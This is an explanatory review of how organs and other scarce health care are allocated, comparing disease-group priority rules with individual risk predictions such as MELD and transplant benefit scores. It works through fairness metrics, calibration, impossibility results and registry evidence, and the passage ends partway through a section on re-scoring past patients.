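# Disease groups or individual predictions: accuracy and fairness in algorithms that allocate health care

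## Two ways to rank patients for a scarce treatment

Donor livers are always scarce, intensive-care beds are scarce in a bad winter, and a new vaccine is scarce for its first few months. Whoever runs the health system must then rank patients, and there are two basic ways to do it. A disease-group rule gives everyone with the same diagnosis the same priority, or the same right to treatment. An individual-level prediction estimates one person's outcome from that person's own age, blood tests, scans and so on, using a statistical model fitted to the records of similar people. Most real schemes mix the two.

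Prediction is attractive because two people with the same diagnosis can face very different risks. It is harder to say whether prediction also treats groups of patients more fairly. The fullest evidence on this question comes from liver transplantation. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which allocates organs in the UK, has offered livers from brain-dead donors mostly in order of an individual score, the Transplant Benefit Score. US policy still gives the same priority to everyone whose liver cancer falls within set limits (Liu, Neckermann and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma*).

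### One liver, two patients

Two patients could both use the same liver. One is a 60-year-old man with hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC), the most common cancer that starts in the liver. His tumour is small and the rest of his liver still works. The other is a 56-year-old woman who has no cancer, but cirrhosis has scarred her liver so badly that it is failing. Doctors grade liver failure with the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score from 6 to 40 that combines a few blood tests to estimate the risk of death over the next three months. He scores 12 and she scores 25. The patients are invented, but their ages and scores are the medians for the two diagnoses in *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* (Goudsmit, Tushuizen and colleagues, 2023), which studied about 37,000 people who received a liver in the US between 2010 and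 2019.

Under a disease-group rule, the man's place on the list depends on his diagnosis and the score chosen for it. *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3 Reduces the Mortality of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Pouramin, Allen and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme in Atlantic Canada that, until 2020, gave patients with hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC) a score of 22 if their blood-test score was lower. Transplant doctors call such additions exception points. Under that rule, the woman, who has a score of 25, goes ahead of the man, who has HCC and gets 22. If the programme had chosen 28, he and every other HCC patient on the list would go ahead of her, whatever the size of their tumours.

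An individual-level prediction starts from how long each of them is likely to live with and without the transplant. Goudsmit and colleagues estimated both from the US registry, using a version of MELD that includes blood sodium for the later years. For HCC patients with scores of 10 to 13, a transplant added 0.99 years of life over the following five years. For patients without cancer who scored 22 to 25, it added 2.20 years. She therefore goes first under this method too. If she recovered slightly, to a score of 20, the flat rule would put him ahead, 22 to 20, but the prediction would still favour her, by 1.65 years to 0.99.

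His cancer still counts in the prediction, as one factor among several. If they both had a score of 16, a transplant would add about 1.60 years for someone like him and 1.07 for someone like her, so he would get the liver.

The flat rule also treats people with the same diagnosis as if they had the same risk. Kwong, Hameed and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning to predict waitlist dropout among liver transplant candidates with hepatocellular*, fitted a model to 18,920 US patients with HCC to predict who would leave the waiting list because they had died or become too ill. One of their example patients has a 3 cm tumour, a liver that works well, and a level of 100 for alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), a tumour marker in the blood. That patient's risk of dropping out within a year is 18%. Another, with a 3 cm tumour, an AFP of 400 and a failing liver, has a risk of 59%. Most of this gap comes from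 the liver rather than the cancer, since a third patient, whose AFP also averages 400 but whose liver works well, has a risk of 21%.

### Need, benefit and the thing a model predicts

Need is the expected outcome without treatment, and benefit is how much treatment should improve it. In the US data, a patient without cancer who scores 22 can expect to live about two of the next five years without a transplant and about four with one, so the benefit is about two years. Under NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), benefit also depends on the particular liver on offer, since an older or damaged organ adds less.

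Patients with greater need usually benefit more from a transplant, but among the very sick, patients with similar need can benefit by different amounts. At scores of 35 to 40, patients with and without HCC have similarly poor prospects on the waiting list, so a rule based only on need would hardly separate them. The HCC patients gain less from a transplant, 2.90 years against 3.38, because fewer of them live long afterwards. Goudsmit and colleagues suspect this is because the cancer comes back. Patients without cancer who scored below 10 lost about 0.12 years on average by having a transplant.

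Nobody can observe the benefit of a transplant directly, because no patient lives both with and without one. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between their short formula and the survival benefit of the patients in their validation group, but they calculated that benefit with their own survival models. The correlation is good evidence that the short formula reproduces the models' results, but much weaker evidence that either the formula or the models correctly estimate how much patients benefit.

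A model's target variable, the outcome it is trained to predict, may differ from what the people using the model care about. Kwong and colleagues chose dropout from the waiting list, whereas Liu and colleagues chose months of life gained. A patient with an aggressive tumour may well rank high on risk of dropout but lower on months gained if the cancer is likely to return in the new liver, and Kwong and colleagues warn that doctors need to weigh the risk of dropout against the risk of recurrence. *What is Fair?*, a review of fairness in medical machine learning by Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), cites a much cruder mismatch, in which a commercial programme predicted spending on health care when its purpose was to find people who were ill.

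### Accuracy, bias and fairness

A score is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the observed rates, so of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. Ranking accuracy is how often, in a pair of people, a score places the one with the worse outcome higher. Researchers measure it with the AUC or the concordance index, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect order. The dropout model of Kwong and colleagues reached 0.74, so it ordered roughly three in four pairs correctly.

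A model can be well calibrated but rank patients poorly, or the reverse. If it gives every patient the average risk, its overall calibration is perfect but its ranking is worthless. Doubling every patient's predicted risk makes all the numbers wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged. Goudsmit and colleagues' model of survival after transplant is a mild example of the first case. It scored only 0.62 on ranking, though its predicted survival rates closely matched the observed ones. Their waiting-list model scored 0.86 on ranking. Since benefit is the difference between the two models' predictions, the waiting-list model probably has more influence on how a benefit score ranks patients.

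Calibration matters most for comparisons between groups. If a model's predicted risks are too low for everyone in one group, the whole group moves down the queue, even if the model ranks its members correctly relative to each other. An error that runs in the same direction for an identifiable group is a systematic bias. MELD, for example, understates the risk to people with HCC. Random error also sometimes deprives someone of a liver, but it doesn't affect the same people each time.

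Group fairness requires that some quantity be equal across groups, but many quantities could be chosen. Equal shares would mean that patients with and without HCC receive livers at the same rate. Equal error rates would mean that, among patients who will die within the year, the score ranks the same fraction too low in each group. Equal calibration would mean that a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to an actual risk of 20%, whatever the diagnosis. Gao and colleagues find that health researchers seldom ask for equal shares, because diseases are often not equally common across groups (multiple sclerosis, for instance, affects more women than men). Some of these requirements cannot be met together when the groups' underlying risks differ.

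### An individual prediction is also about a group

Calling these scores "individual" is a slight overstatement. A patient's 59% risk of dropping out within a year is an estimate based on what happened to earlier patients with similar clotting, bilirubin, AFP, tumour size and ascites (fluid in the abdomen). Doctors can't measure that risk directly, as they can bilirubin. Using the record of similar cases as a forecast is called reference class forecasting.

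The people who build a model decide which patients count as similar. Kwong and colleagues started with 1,181 variables and kept five. Liu and colleagues built their score from three (MELD, AFP and a measure of tumour size and number) and deliberately left out age, sex and race. The same patient would belong to a different class in each model, and could get a different forecast, even if neither team made a mistake. Features that nobody records can't define a class. The US registry lacks the tumour's grade, meaning how abnormal its cells look, so two people whose cancers will behave quite differently can get identical predicted risks.

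A disease-group rule works the same way with a much bigger class. Among all the HCC patients whom Kwong and colleagues studied, 17.2% dropped out within a year, and the figure would have been higher if so many of the others had not received a liver in the meantime. As a forecast, 17.2% is about right for the first example patient, at 18%, but far too low for the patient at 59%. Some rules fall in between. Kwong and colleagues note that Québec gives more points to patients with larger or more numerous tumours, which divides the HCC group into a few bands.

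The choice is therefore between coarse and fine groups. Fine groups separate patients who share a diagnosis, but some have few members. Of the roughly 7,000 patients in the US study whose cancers were within the usual limits, only about 4.5% had scores of 30 or more, and Goudsmit and colleagues advise caution about their estimates for those patients. Forecasts for a finer group can also be biased, because they will reflect any past differences in how doctors listed or treated such patients.

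### Why blood tests understate the danger of liver cancer

MELD is simple enough to write out. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, it is

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

where ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Take the first two example patients from Kwong and colleagues and assume a normal creatinine of 1.0 for both. The one whose liver works well has a bilirubin of 1 and an INR of 1, so all the logarithms are zero and the score is 6, the minimum. The one with the failing liver has a bilirubin of 3 and an INR of 2, which makes 18. Now let the first patient's tumour grow from 3 cm to 6 cm. The score is still 6, because the formula has no term for a tumour. It will move only once the cancer has damaged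 enough liver to upset the blood tests.

By then it may be too late for a transplant, because people with HCC typically die of tumour progression rather than liver failure (Goudsmit, 2022, *Improving survival prediction models for liver transplantation candidates*). Doctors also screen people who already have cirrhosis. According to *Comparative study on liver transplantation with and without hepatocellular carcinoma with cirrhosis*, a study of Brazilian patients, this tends to reveal the cancer before liver function has changed much. HCC patients therefore usually have low scores. Among the Canadian patients of Pouramin and colleagues before 2020, the median blood-test score was 10 with HCC and 21 without. In France, 75.7% of HCC patients scored below 15 in 2013 (*Matching Graft Quality to Recipient's Disease Severity Based on the Survival Benefit*).

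In *Development of a Korean Liver Allocation System*, a nationwide study, HCC patients with scores of 14 to 20 survived on the waiting list about as well as patients without cancer who scored 21 to 25. Those below 14 did about as well as patients without cancer at 14 to 17. Above 20 the cancer made no difference, presumably because liver failure at that stage kills faster than the tumour does. The score therefore understates the risk by several points on a 40-point scale, in the range where most HCC patients fall. This doesn't mean they should go ahead of everyone else, since even a corrected score would often rank them below someone whose liver is failing badly.

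The UK's blood-test score, UKELD, adds sodium to the same ingredients and has the same gap. Under NHSBT's *Liver Transplantation* (2026), which sets out who may join the UK list, people with chronic liver disease qualify at a UKELD of 49 or more, the level at which more than 9% would die within a year without a transplant. People with HCC qualify separately, based on the size and number of their tumours, such as one of up to 5 cm or as many as five of up to 3 cm each. So although the UK ranks patients by individual prediction, it uses a disease-group rule to decide who may be ranked.

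A blood-test score alone will not properly rank patients with HCC and patients with liver failure on the same list. The allocator can add a correction for the diagnosis, as the US does, or build a model that also includes information about the tumour, as the UK did.

Several kinds of evidence can help show which ranking method is fairer. Mathematical arguments can establish what no score could achieve with any data, but not how much that matters in a particular clinic. Registry studies follow thousands of real patients, but only those whom doctors put on a list. Comparing models with and without age, sex or race shows how much each adds to accuracy. Researchers can simulate an old waiting list under a new rule before exposing anyone to it, but the results depend on assumptions about survival and about which organs surgeons accept. Audits check a score already in use against what happened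 to each group, and can reveal unintended bias. Before-and-after comparisons measure the effect of a change on actual patients, but that measurement includes the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they are rare for allocation rules. National programmes show whether a prediction can work at scale. Surveys and consultations record what people think is fair, which outcome data cannot settle.

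## Theory: what finer predictions can and cannot correct

### One example in full

Suppose 200 people are waiting for a liver, 100 with cancer and 100 with cirrhosis. Without a transplant, 20 in each group will die within two years. The cancer group contains 50 people with a 5% risk and 50 with a 35% risk, but the score does not use tumour data, so it gives all 100 the group average of 20%. Blood tests do separate the cirrhosis patients, and the score correctly gives 50 of them a risk of 10% and the other 50 a risk of 30%. For simplicity, assume that a transplant removes the risk entirely.

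Now suppose 100 livers arrive. The 50 cirrhosis patients at 30% go first, which averts 15 deaths (50 × 0.30). The cancer patients all tie at 20%, so the allocator gives them the other 50 livers at random and averts 10 deaths, for a total of 25. If the score separated high-risk from low-risk cancer patients, the livers would go to the 50 cancer patients at 35% and the 50 cirrhosis patients at 30%, and would avert 17.5 + 15 = 32.5 deaths. Each disease would still get 50 livers. The gain comes entirely from choosing better among the cancer patients, because the random draw gave about 25 livers to people whose risk was only 5%.

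The table repeats the calculation for 50 and 150 livers. It also includes a lottery among all 200 patients, which is equivalent to a pure disease-group rule here because both diseases have the same average risk.

| Livers | Lottery: deaths averted | Group score for cancer: deaths averted | Cancer patients' livers | Individual scores: deaths averted | Cancer patients' livers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
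| 50 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 17.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 32.5 | 50 |
| 150 | 30 | 35 | 100 | 37.5 | 50 |

Individual scores avert the most deaths in every row. The change in the cancer group's share depends on supply. With 50 livers, the share rises from none to all; with 100, it doesn't change; and with 150, it falls from two thirds to one third. A health system that switched to individual scores and then compared shares by disease could report that cancer patients had gained, lost or stayed level, even though the patients were the same in each case.

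The group score is also calibrated, since it assigns cancer patients a 20% risk and 20% of them die. Yet with 50 livers it excludes the 50 patients with the highest risk on the whole list, which is the best argument for individual scores. But under individual scores, the cirrhosis patients at 30% get no livers because other patients are at 35%, so a five-point error can also decide who gets every liver.

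### Errors that individual scores leave in place

The example gave the true risks, but a real model has to estimate them from past records. If those records are skewed for one disease, the scores for that disease will be too.

Suppose the records follow patients for one year instead of two. Every cirrhosis death happens in the first year, but half of the cancer deaths happen in the second. A model that fits these records perfectly still gives the cirrhosis patients risks of 10% and 30%, but it gives the cancer patients 2.5% and 17.5%. When 50 livers arrive, they all go to cirrhosis patients, and the cancer patients whose true risk is 35% get none. The result is the same as under the group score, with 15 deaths averted. Collecting more records wouldn't help, since a million of them with one year's follow-up would only estimate the 17.5% more precisely. With 100 livers, the error does no harm,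 because cancer patients at 17.5% still rank above cirrhosis patients at 10%, so the harm from a biased score depends on how far down the ranking the supply reaches.

A badly chosen target variable has the same effect. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues report in *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) that the commercial programme trained on spending systematically underpredicted risk for African Americans. A finer version with more variables would have predicted spending better but could well have kept the bias.

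Records can also stop early for reasons related to risk. For example, a patient's record of survival on the waiting list ends on the day of the transplant. Statisticians call such records censored, and the usual corrections assume that, within a group, censoring is unrelated to a person's risk. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues state this assumption for their own method. It is false for a liver waiting list, because the allocator tries to give livers to the sickest people first. If patients with one disease also tend to get transplants sooner, the error will differ between diseases.

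Small groups cause a different problem, because chance can put their estimates in the wrong order. Suppose the estimates of 35% and 30% each came from the records of 50 earlier patients. The 35% estimate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and the two estimates would come out in the wrong order roughly three times in ten. With 1,000 records for each estimate, that would happen less than once in a hundred.

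Random error in fitting a model can hurt the same people for years, because developers usually fit a model once and then keep using it. If chance made the estimate for a small group too low, it stays too low for every member of that group until somebody refits the model. The error therefore becomes a systematic bias in use, and it is likely to be larger for smaller groups.

There is a sign of this in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024), which models five-year diabetes risk in 477,558 volunteers from UK Biobank, a large research database. Of these volunteers, 94.3% were white, 2.1% Asian and 1.6% Black. In the Asian, Black and other minority groups, every model's predictions were too extreme, with high risks predicted too high and low risks too low. Even 1.6% of that cohort is more than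 7,000 people, far more than most liver registries could offer for a rare diagnosis.

### Ranking within a disease and ranking across diseases

Building a separate model for each disease, as the UK did for liver patients with and without cancer, should improve the ranking within each disease, because each model can use the facts that matter for its own patients, such as tumour size. But separate models don't guarantee a good ranking across diseases, which the allocator needs because patients with cancer and cirrhosis are on the same list for each liver.

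The one-year follow-up error in the example halves every cancer patient's score but leaves the order within the cancer group unchanged, so the ranking accuracy (AUC) in that group is 0.73 both before and after the error. Among cirrhosis patients it is 0.66 both times. Somebody who checked each model's AUC on its own patients would therefore not find the error.

When a pair consists of a cancer patient who dies and a cirrhosis patient who survives, the true risks rank the cancer patient higher 88% of the time. The halved scores do so 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the cirrhosis patient dies and the cancer patient survives, the true risks rank the cirrhosis patient higher 59% of the time and the halved scores 90% of the time.

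Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues turned this idea into a measure for outcomes that unfold over time, such as death on a waiting list. They call it the group-conditional concordance index, or xCI:

xCI(a, b) = P(R_i > R_j | T_i < T_j, i in group a, j in group b)

R is the predicted risk and T is the time until the event. Among pairs in which the person from group a has the event first, the measure is the fraction in which the model gave that person the higher risk. Swapping a and b gives the measure for the opposite direction. When a and b are the same group, the measure is the ordinary concordance index within that group.

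They also proved, for a simple model of survival times, the point that the halved scores illustrate. If a model adds a constant to the risk score of everyone in group a, the constant cancels out when two members of group a are compared, so the ranking within the group can't change. The constant doesn't cancel when a member of group a is compared with a member of group b. Increasing it makes the model better at ranking pairs in which the member of group a has the event first, and worse at ranking pairs in which the member of group b does. The overall concordance index averages the model's performance on each kind of pair, weighted by how often that kind occurs. If members of one group rarely have the event before members of the other, the model can rank those pairs badly with little effect on its overall index.

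The differences in real data are large. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues fitted three kinds of survival model to predict stroke within ten years, using Black and white participants from three American cohort studies. The most common kind, the Cox model, correctly ranked 72% of pairs of Black participants and 75% of pairs of white participants. When a pair had one Black and one white participant, the model ranked the Black participant as higher risk in 83% of the pairs where that person had the stroke first, but ranked the white participant as higher risk in only 62% of the pairs where that person had it first. In a Minnesota dataset of 7,874 people aged 50 or over, a Cox model of mortality correctly ranked 80% of the pairs in which a man died before a woman, but only 43% of those in which the woman died first. Leaving sex out of the model nearly closed that gap.

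With four groups there are 16 of these figures, which is a lot to interpret. A second paper with some of the same authors, *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), reduces them to one figure per group. The group-level concordance index, gCI, covers every pair in which at least one person belongs to the group. A related measure, gAUC, does the same for yes-or-no outcomes. The team tested both on PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular risk, with a test set of 166,088 patients.

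The within-group index was 0.683 for patients with public insurance and 0.787 for those with private insurance. On the gCI, which also counts comparisons with patients outside the group, the figures were 0.630 and 0.816, so the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.19. Differences by race also grew. Within-group figures for Black, white and Asian patients were all between 0.769 and 0.777, but the gCI was 0.840 for Asian patients, 0.765 for Black patients and 0.767 for white patients.

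The gAUC results show the opposite pattern. Asian patients had the lowest gAUC, at 0.710, while Black and white patients were at 0.79. Hispanic patients had a higher gCI than non-Hispanic patients (0.841 against 0.775) but a lower gAUC (0.710 against 0.785). Wang, Hong and colleagues describe the two patterns as "related but not identical", which seems to understate the difference. With the same data and predictions, the choice between two closely related measures changed which group the model seemed to serve worse. Unequal follow-up could be the reason, because gCI uses only pairs in which the earlier event is known, while gAUC counts everyone without a recorded event as a non-case, however briefly doctors followed them. Wang, Hong and colleagues also warn that the estimates for small groups are highly uncertain.

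Gaps like these can arise even when the scores are perfectly accurate. In the worked example, the true risks gave 88% in one direction and 59% in the other because the high-risk cancer patients ranked above everybody else. A large gap between directions is therefore a good reason to check whether the scores are calibrated for each group, but it can't establish bias by itself. A developer who trained a model to close the gap might have to make accurate scores wrong.

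### Why some fairness requirements conflict

Suppose a hospital flags patients as urgent when their predicted risk passes some level, and that 40% of patients with disease A will die within the year, compared with 20% of those with disease B. Two requirements seem reasonable. The flag should have the same predictive value for both diseases, so that if 60% of flagged A patients would die, 60% of flagged B patients would too. Its error rates should also be the same for both diseases.

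Take 1,000 patients with each disease, and let the flag miss 30% of those who will die.

With disease A, 400 people will die and the hospital flags 280 of them. If those 280 are 60% of all flagged A patients, the hospital flagged 467 people, of whom 187 would have survived. There are 600 survivors in all, so the false positive rate is 187/600, or 31%.

With disease B, 200 patients will die, and the flag identifies 140 of them. These 140 are 60% of the 233 flagged patients. The other 93 will survive, and they make up 12% of the 800 survivors.

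Nothing in this calculation depends on how the model works. Once the hospital has fixed the predictive value and the miss rate, the difference in death rates settles the false positive rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote the relation as

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the base rate (the share of the group who will have the outcome), PPV is the predictive value, FNR the miss rate and FPR the false positive rate. If p differs between two groups and PPV is equal, FPR and FNR can't both be equal. Insisting on equal errors only moves the problem. If disease A also had a false positive rate of 12%, its 280 correct flags would come with only 70 wrong ones, so a flag would mean an 80% risk of death for A and still 60% for B. A doctor who knew this would reasonably start to treat the two flags differently.

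Chouldechova was writing about criminal justice, where the dispute began. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white defendants. The company replied that a high-risk label had the same predictive value for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

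A patient wrongly labelled high-risk gets a liver earlier than necessary, whereas a defendant given the same wrong label may get a harsher penalty. The 31% of false positives in disease A is therefore an advantage for A's patients, and patients further down the list, in both groups, wait longer because of it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cut-off. Their three conditions are that the scores are calibrated within each group, that the average score among people who have the outcome is the same in both groups, and that the average score among people who don't have it is also the same.

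The core of the argument is short. Call the average score of people with the outcome x, and the average score of those without it y. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so

p = x·p + y·(1 − p), which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x).

If x and y are the same for both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction (x = 1 and y = 0), where everyone who will have the outcome scores 100% and everyone else scores zero, so the last fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if the conditions hold approximately, the groups must have approximately equal base rates or the predictions must be approximately perfect. The result applies to any way of assigning risks, including a doctor's judgement.

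Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but a committee that chose its score by those conditions alone could pick the one that saves the fewest lives. In the liver example, both diseases have a base rate of 20%, and giving all 200 patients a score of 20% meets every condition. This is the lottery, which averts 20 deaths with 100 livers. The true individual risks avert 32.5 but fail two of the conditions, since the cancer patients who die have an average score of 31% and the cirrhosis patients who die have an average of 25%.

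### The reply: thresholds and net benefit

One response is that equal error rates are the wrong goal in medicine. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that a model should be well calibrated for every group, and that clinicians should treat everyone whose risk is high enough for treatment to do more good than harm. If treating someone needlessly does one unit of harm and treating someone who needs it does nine units of good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If these harms and benefits are the same in every group and the scores are calibrated, 10% is the best threshold for all of them. Groups with different underlying risks will have different error rates at that threshold, and equalizing those rates means treating some people below it or failing to treat some people above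 it.

They tested this on predictions of the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and similar events, which American doctors use to decide who should take statins. They compared ordinary models with models penalized during training for unequal error rates or unequal accuracy, and with models trained to do as well as possible for the worst-served group. They defined groups by race, ethnicity, sex and illnesses such as diabetes. Training for fairness typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold.

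Pfohl and colleagues state two conditions explicitly. The outcome data must be equally accurate for all groups, and nothing must limit how many people doctors can treat. The second condition holds well enough for statins, because prescribing them to one patient doesn't leave fewer for another, but it fails for livers. When 50 livers are available for 200 people, the supply sets the threshold, and nobody chooses it by weighing harms and benefits. Calibration still matters on a shared list, but the claim that every group can have its own best outcome no longer holds, because giving a liver to one patient leaves fewer for the others.

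Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues looked at exactly this situation. They start from net benefit, a standard measure that counts the people a model correctly sends for treatment and subtracts those it sends needlessly, with a weight that depends on the threshold. With a 15% threshold, for instance, about six needless referrals cancel out one correct one. Net benefit is a poor measure for comparing groups, though. If nobody gets any treatment, it is zero for every group, even when one group has far more of the disease. They therefore put the disease burden back in, and call the result subgroup net benefit:

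sNB = 1 − π + (λ/N) × (TP − t/(1 − t) × FP)

Here π is the share of the group who will have the outcome, N is the size of the group, t is the threshold, and TP and FP are the numbers of correct and needless treatments. λ is how well the treatment works, from 0 for no benefit to 1 for a complete cure. A group with no disease scores 1, and a group in which everyone gets the disease and nobody is treated scores 0.

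The paper uses its diabetes model to decide who should get a lifestyle programme, with a threshold of 15% and λ of 0.58, the reduction in risk from one such programme. With no programme, white people scored 9,801 out of 10,000 and Asian people 9,380, because about 2% and 6% of them respectively developed diabetes within five years. With the model, the scores rose to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48. These figures are for the version of the model that included ethnicity; the version without it underestimated the risk of Asian patients and helped them less. Sending a random 5% of people to the programme also narrowed the gap, by 25, but it did so by making both groups worse off, so a measure of the gap alone would have counted it as an improvement.

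For lung cancer screening, they also limited the number of scans. At the usual threshold of a 1.5% risk over six years, about 4.8% of people would be sent for a scan. They capped this at 3% and then at 1%, and allowed a lower threshold for the most deprived fifth of people than for everyone else. Under the 3% cap, moving from the policy that was best overall to the one that was best for the most deprived fifth improved that group's score by 4.2 per 10,000 and worsened the overall score by only 0.8. Under the 1% cap, the figures were 2.8 and 0.7. So the total and the worst-off group's interests do conflict as soon as capacity runs short, but in this case favouring the worst-off group reduced the total only slightly.

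These benefits are calculated rather than observed. They assume that the programme or scan works as well in every group as in the studies that supplied λ, though the formula could use a different λ for each group. That would matter for livers, because a transplant removes less of the risk for some diagnoses than for others. UK Biobank volunteers may also not be typical of the people a real programme would reach.

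### When the group average is good enough

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, argue that individual prediction is often not worth the money, although so far it has looked better than group averages whenever it is accurate. They compare two ways of spending a fixed budget on people who belong to units such as schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods. Individual allocation uses part of the budget to predict everyone's welfare, then helps people in order, starting with the lowest predicted welfare. Unit allocation skips the prediction and sends help to the worst-off units.

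The result depends on several assumptions:

- Prediction costs money, which comes out of the same budget as the help.
- The planner already knows, for free, what share of each unit's members are well off.
- Help adds the same fixed amount to anyone's welfare, up to a maximum, so people who are already near the maximum gain little.
- Whoever runs a unit can mostly avoid giving help to its best-off members.

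They work through a simple case in which the units are evenly spread around an average and everyone in a chosen unit gets help. Let ρ be the average share of people who are already well off, g the spread between units (from 0 for none to 1), B the budget, C the cost of helping everybody and p the price of prediction. Unit allocation is then certain to do at least as well as individual allocation if

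p/B ≥ ρ × (1 − g × (1 − B/C)).

Suppose 30% of people are well off and the budget covers a tenth of the population. If the units are very unequal (g = 0.8), unit allocation does better once prediction costs more than about 8% of the budget. If they are fairly similar (g = 0.2), the threshold is about 25%. If the budget covers half the population instead, the threshold for very unequal units rises from 8% to 18%. Inequality between units helps unit allocation because a person's unit is then a better guide to whether they are well off. A small budget helps because the planner never gets beyond the worst units.

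The general theorem allows for administrators who choose which members of a unit get help. In one illustration, the administrator of a 100-member unit tries to leave out the best-off 25 but includes 10 of them by mistake, so 65 of the 75 people who get help are the right ones. If inequality is high and the budget isn't too large, unit allocation then achieves at least 65/75, or 87%, of the best possible result. It beats even perfect individual prediction if the prediction costs more than 13% of the budget.

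Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with family incomes in American school districts, assuming that prediction costs 20% of the budget. Unit allocation did better than individual allocation in eight districts around Los Angeles and eight in New York State. Individual allocation did better in Utah, where the districts are much more alike.

If diagnoses are the units, the liver example is the worst possible case for unit allocation, because both diseases have the same average risk and so the diagnosis doesn't help predict a patient's risk. The result would be different if the cancer patients faced risks of 32% and 38%, and the cirrhosis patients 5% and 15%. With 100 livers, putting all cancer patients first would avert 35 deaths, the same number as perfect individual scores. With 50 livers, it would avert 17.5 deaths, compared with 19 for perfect scores. Most of the useful information would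 then be in the diagnosis. We would need registry data to tell whether real diseases look more like this or the original example.

Two of the assumptions fit organ allocation badly. The first is that prediction costs money, on which much of the argument depends. A transplant centre already has each patient's blood tests and scans, and although building and checking a model costs something, it doesn't reduce the number of livers available. If prediction is accurate and free, individual allocation can't do worse than allocation by disease group. The second is that an administrator can leave out the best-off members of a group. In a hospital, a doctor would have to choose between patients with the same disease, which is itself a judgement about individuals.

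Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, make the same objection, and add that the model leaves out the cost of travelling between locations. They used court records from St. Louis to compare sending outreach workers to every property in the neighbourhoods with the highest eviction risk with sending them only to properties that a predictive model rated as high risk. With a budget equal to visiting three whole neighbourhoods in the county, and assuming that a visit cuts the risk of eviction by 30%, targeting individual properties would prevent an expected 67 evictions, against 12 for whole neighbourhoods. High-risk properties were scattered across neighbourhoods, even though St. Louis is among the most segregated cities in the United States and so should have suited unit allocation. The predictive model wasn't especially accurate. About 25% of the properties it rated high risk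 in the county had an eviction, and about 8% in the city. This was still accurate enough to be useful, because under 1% of other properties had one.

Other theoretical work mostly supports the direction of Shirali and colleagues' result. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, extend the model to planners who must protect people's data. They find that unit allocation does better when budgets are small, data are expensive, inequality is high and individuals are hard to predict. They also find that the strength of the privacy protection makes little difference to the choice between unit and individual allocation. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) finds that very coarse estimates of each unit's gain can produce a nearly optimal allocation, because the planner only has to rank the units roughly correctly.

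The evidence is mixed on whether better predictions help more when capacity is scarce. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) reports that better estimates are worth more as capacity tightens, but its evidence is one simulation of 500 patients in which prediction costs nothing. In the liver example, the gain doesn't consistently rise or fall with scarcity. Individual scores avert 17% more deaths than the group score with 50 livers, 30% more with 100 and 7% more with 150. The gain depends on whether the livers run out partway through a set of patients with the same group score.

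Better prediction can also require waiting. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025), Shirali and colleagues model a planner who keeps observing people before deciding whom to help. Each individual prediction becomes more accurate, yet the ranking can get worse on average, which reduces the good the planner can still do. Inequality drives this effect. The harm of waiting is more obvious for a patient with a growing tumour. After another six months of observation, a doctor will have a much better idea of how fast the cancer grows, but the patient may be too ill for a transplant.

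## Registry studies of disease-group priority and individual scores

In the worked example, risk varied a lot within each diagnosis. Researchers can check whether this is true of real patients by using transplant registries, to which hospitals report each patient's diagnosis, test results and dates of listing, transplant and death. They can also calculate the score each patient would have had under a different rule and see who would have moved up or down the list.

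### How to re-score past patients

To estimate the benefit of a liver transplant, researchers fit one survival model to the time patients spent waiting and another to the time after transplant. For each recipient, they predict survival with and without the transplant and take the difference. The prediction without a transplant has to come from similar patients who stayed on the list, and those patients are usually healthier because surgeons transplant the sickest first.

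Suppose 100 very sick and 100 less sick patients join a transplant list, and that without transplants 40 of the very sick and 10 of the less sick would die within three months. Surgeons immediately transplant 50 of the very sick. Of the 50 very sick patients still waiting, 20 die, and so do 10 of the less sick. The death rate among those still waiting is 30 in 150, or 20%, but the rate for the whole list without transplants would have been 50 in 200, or 25%.

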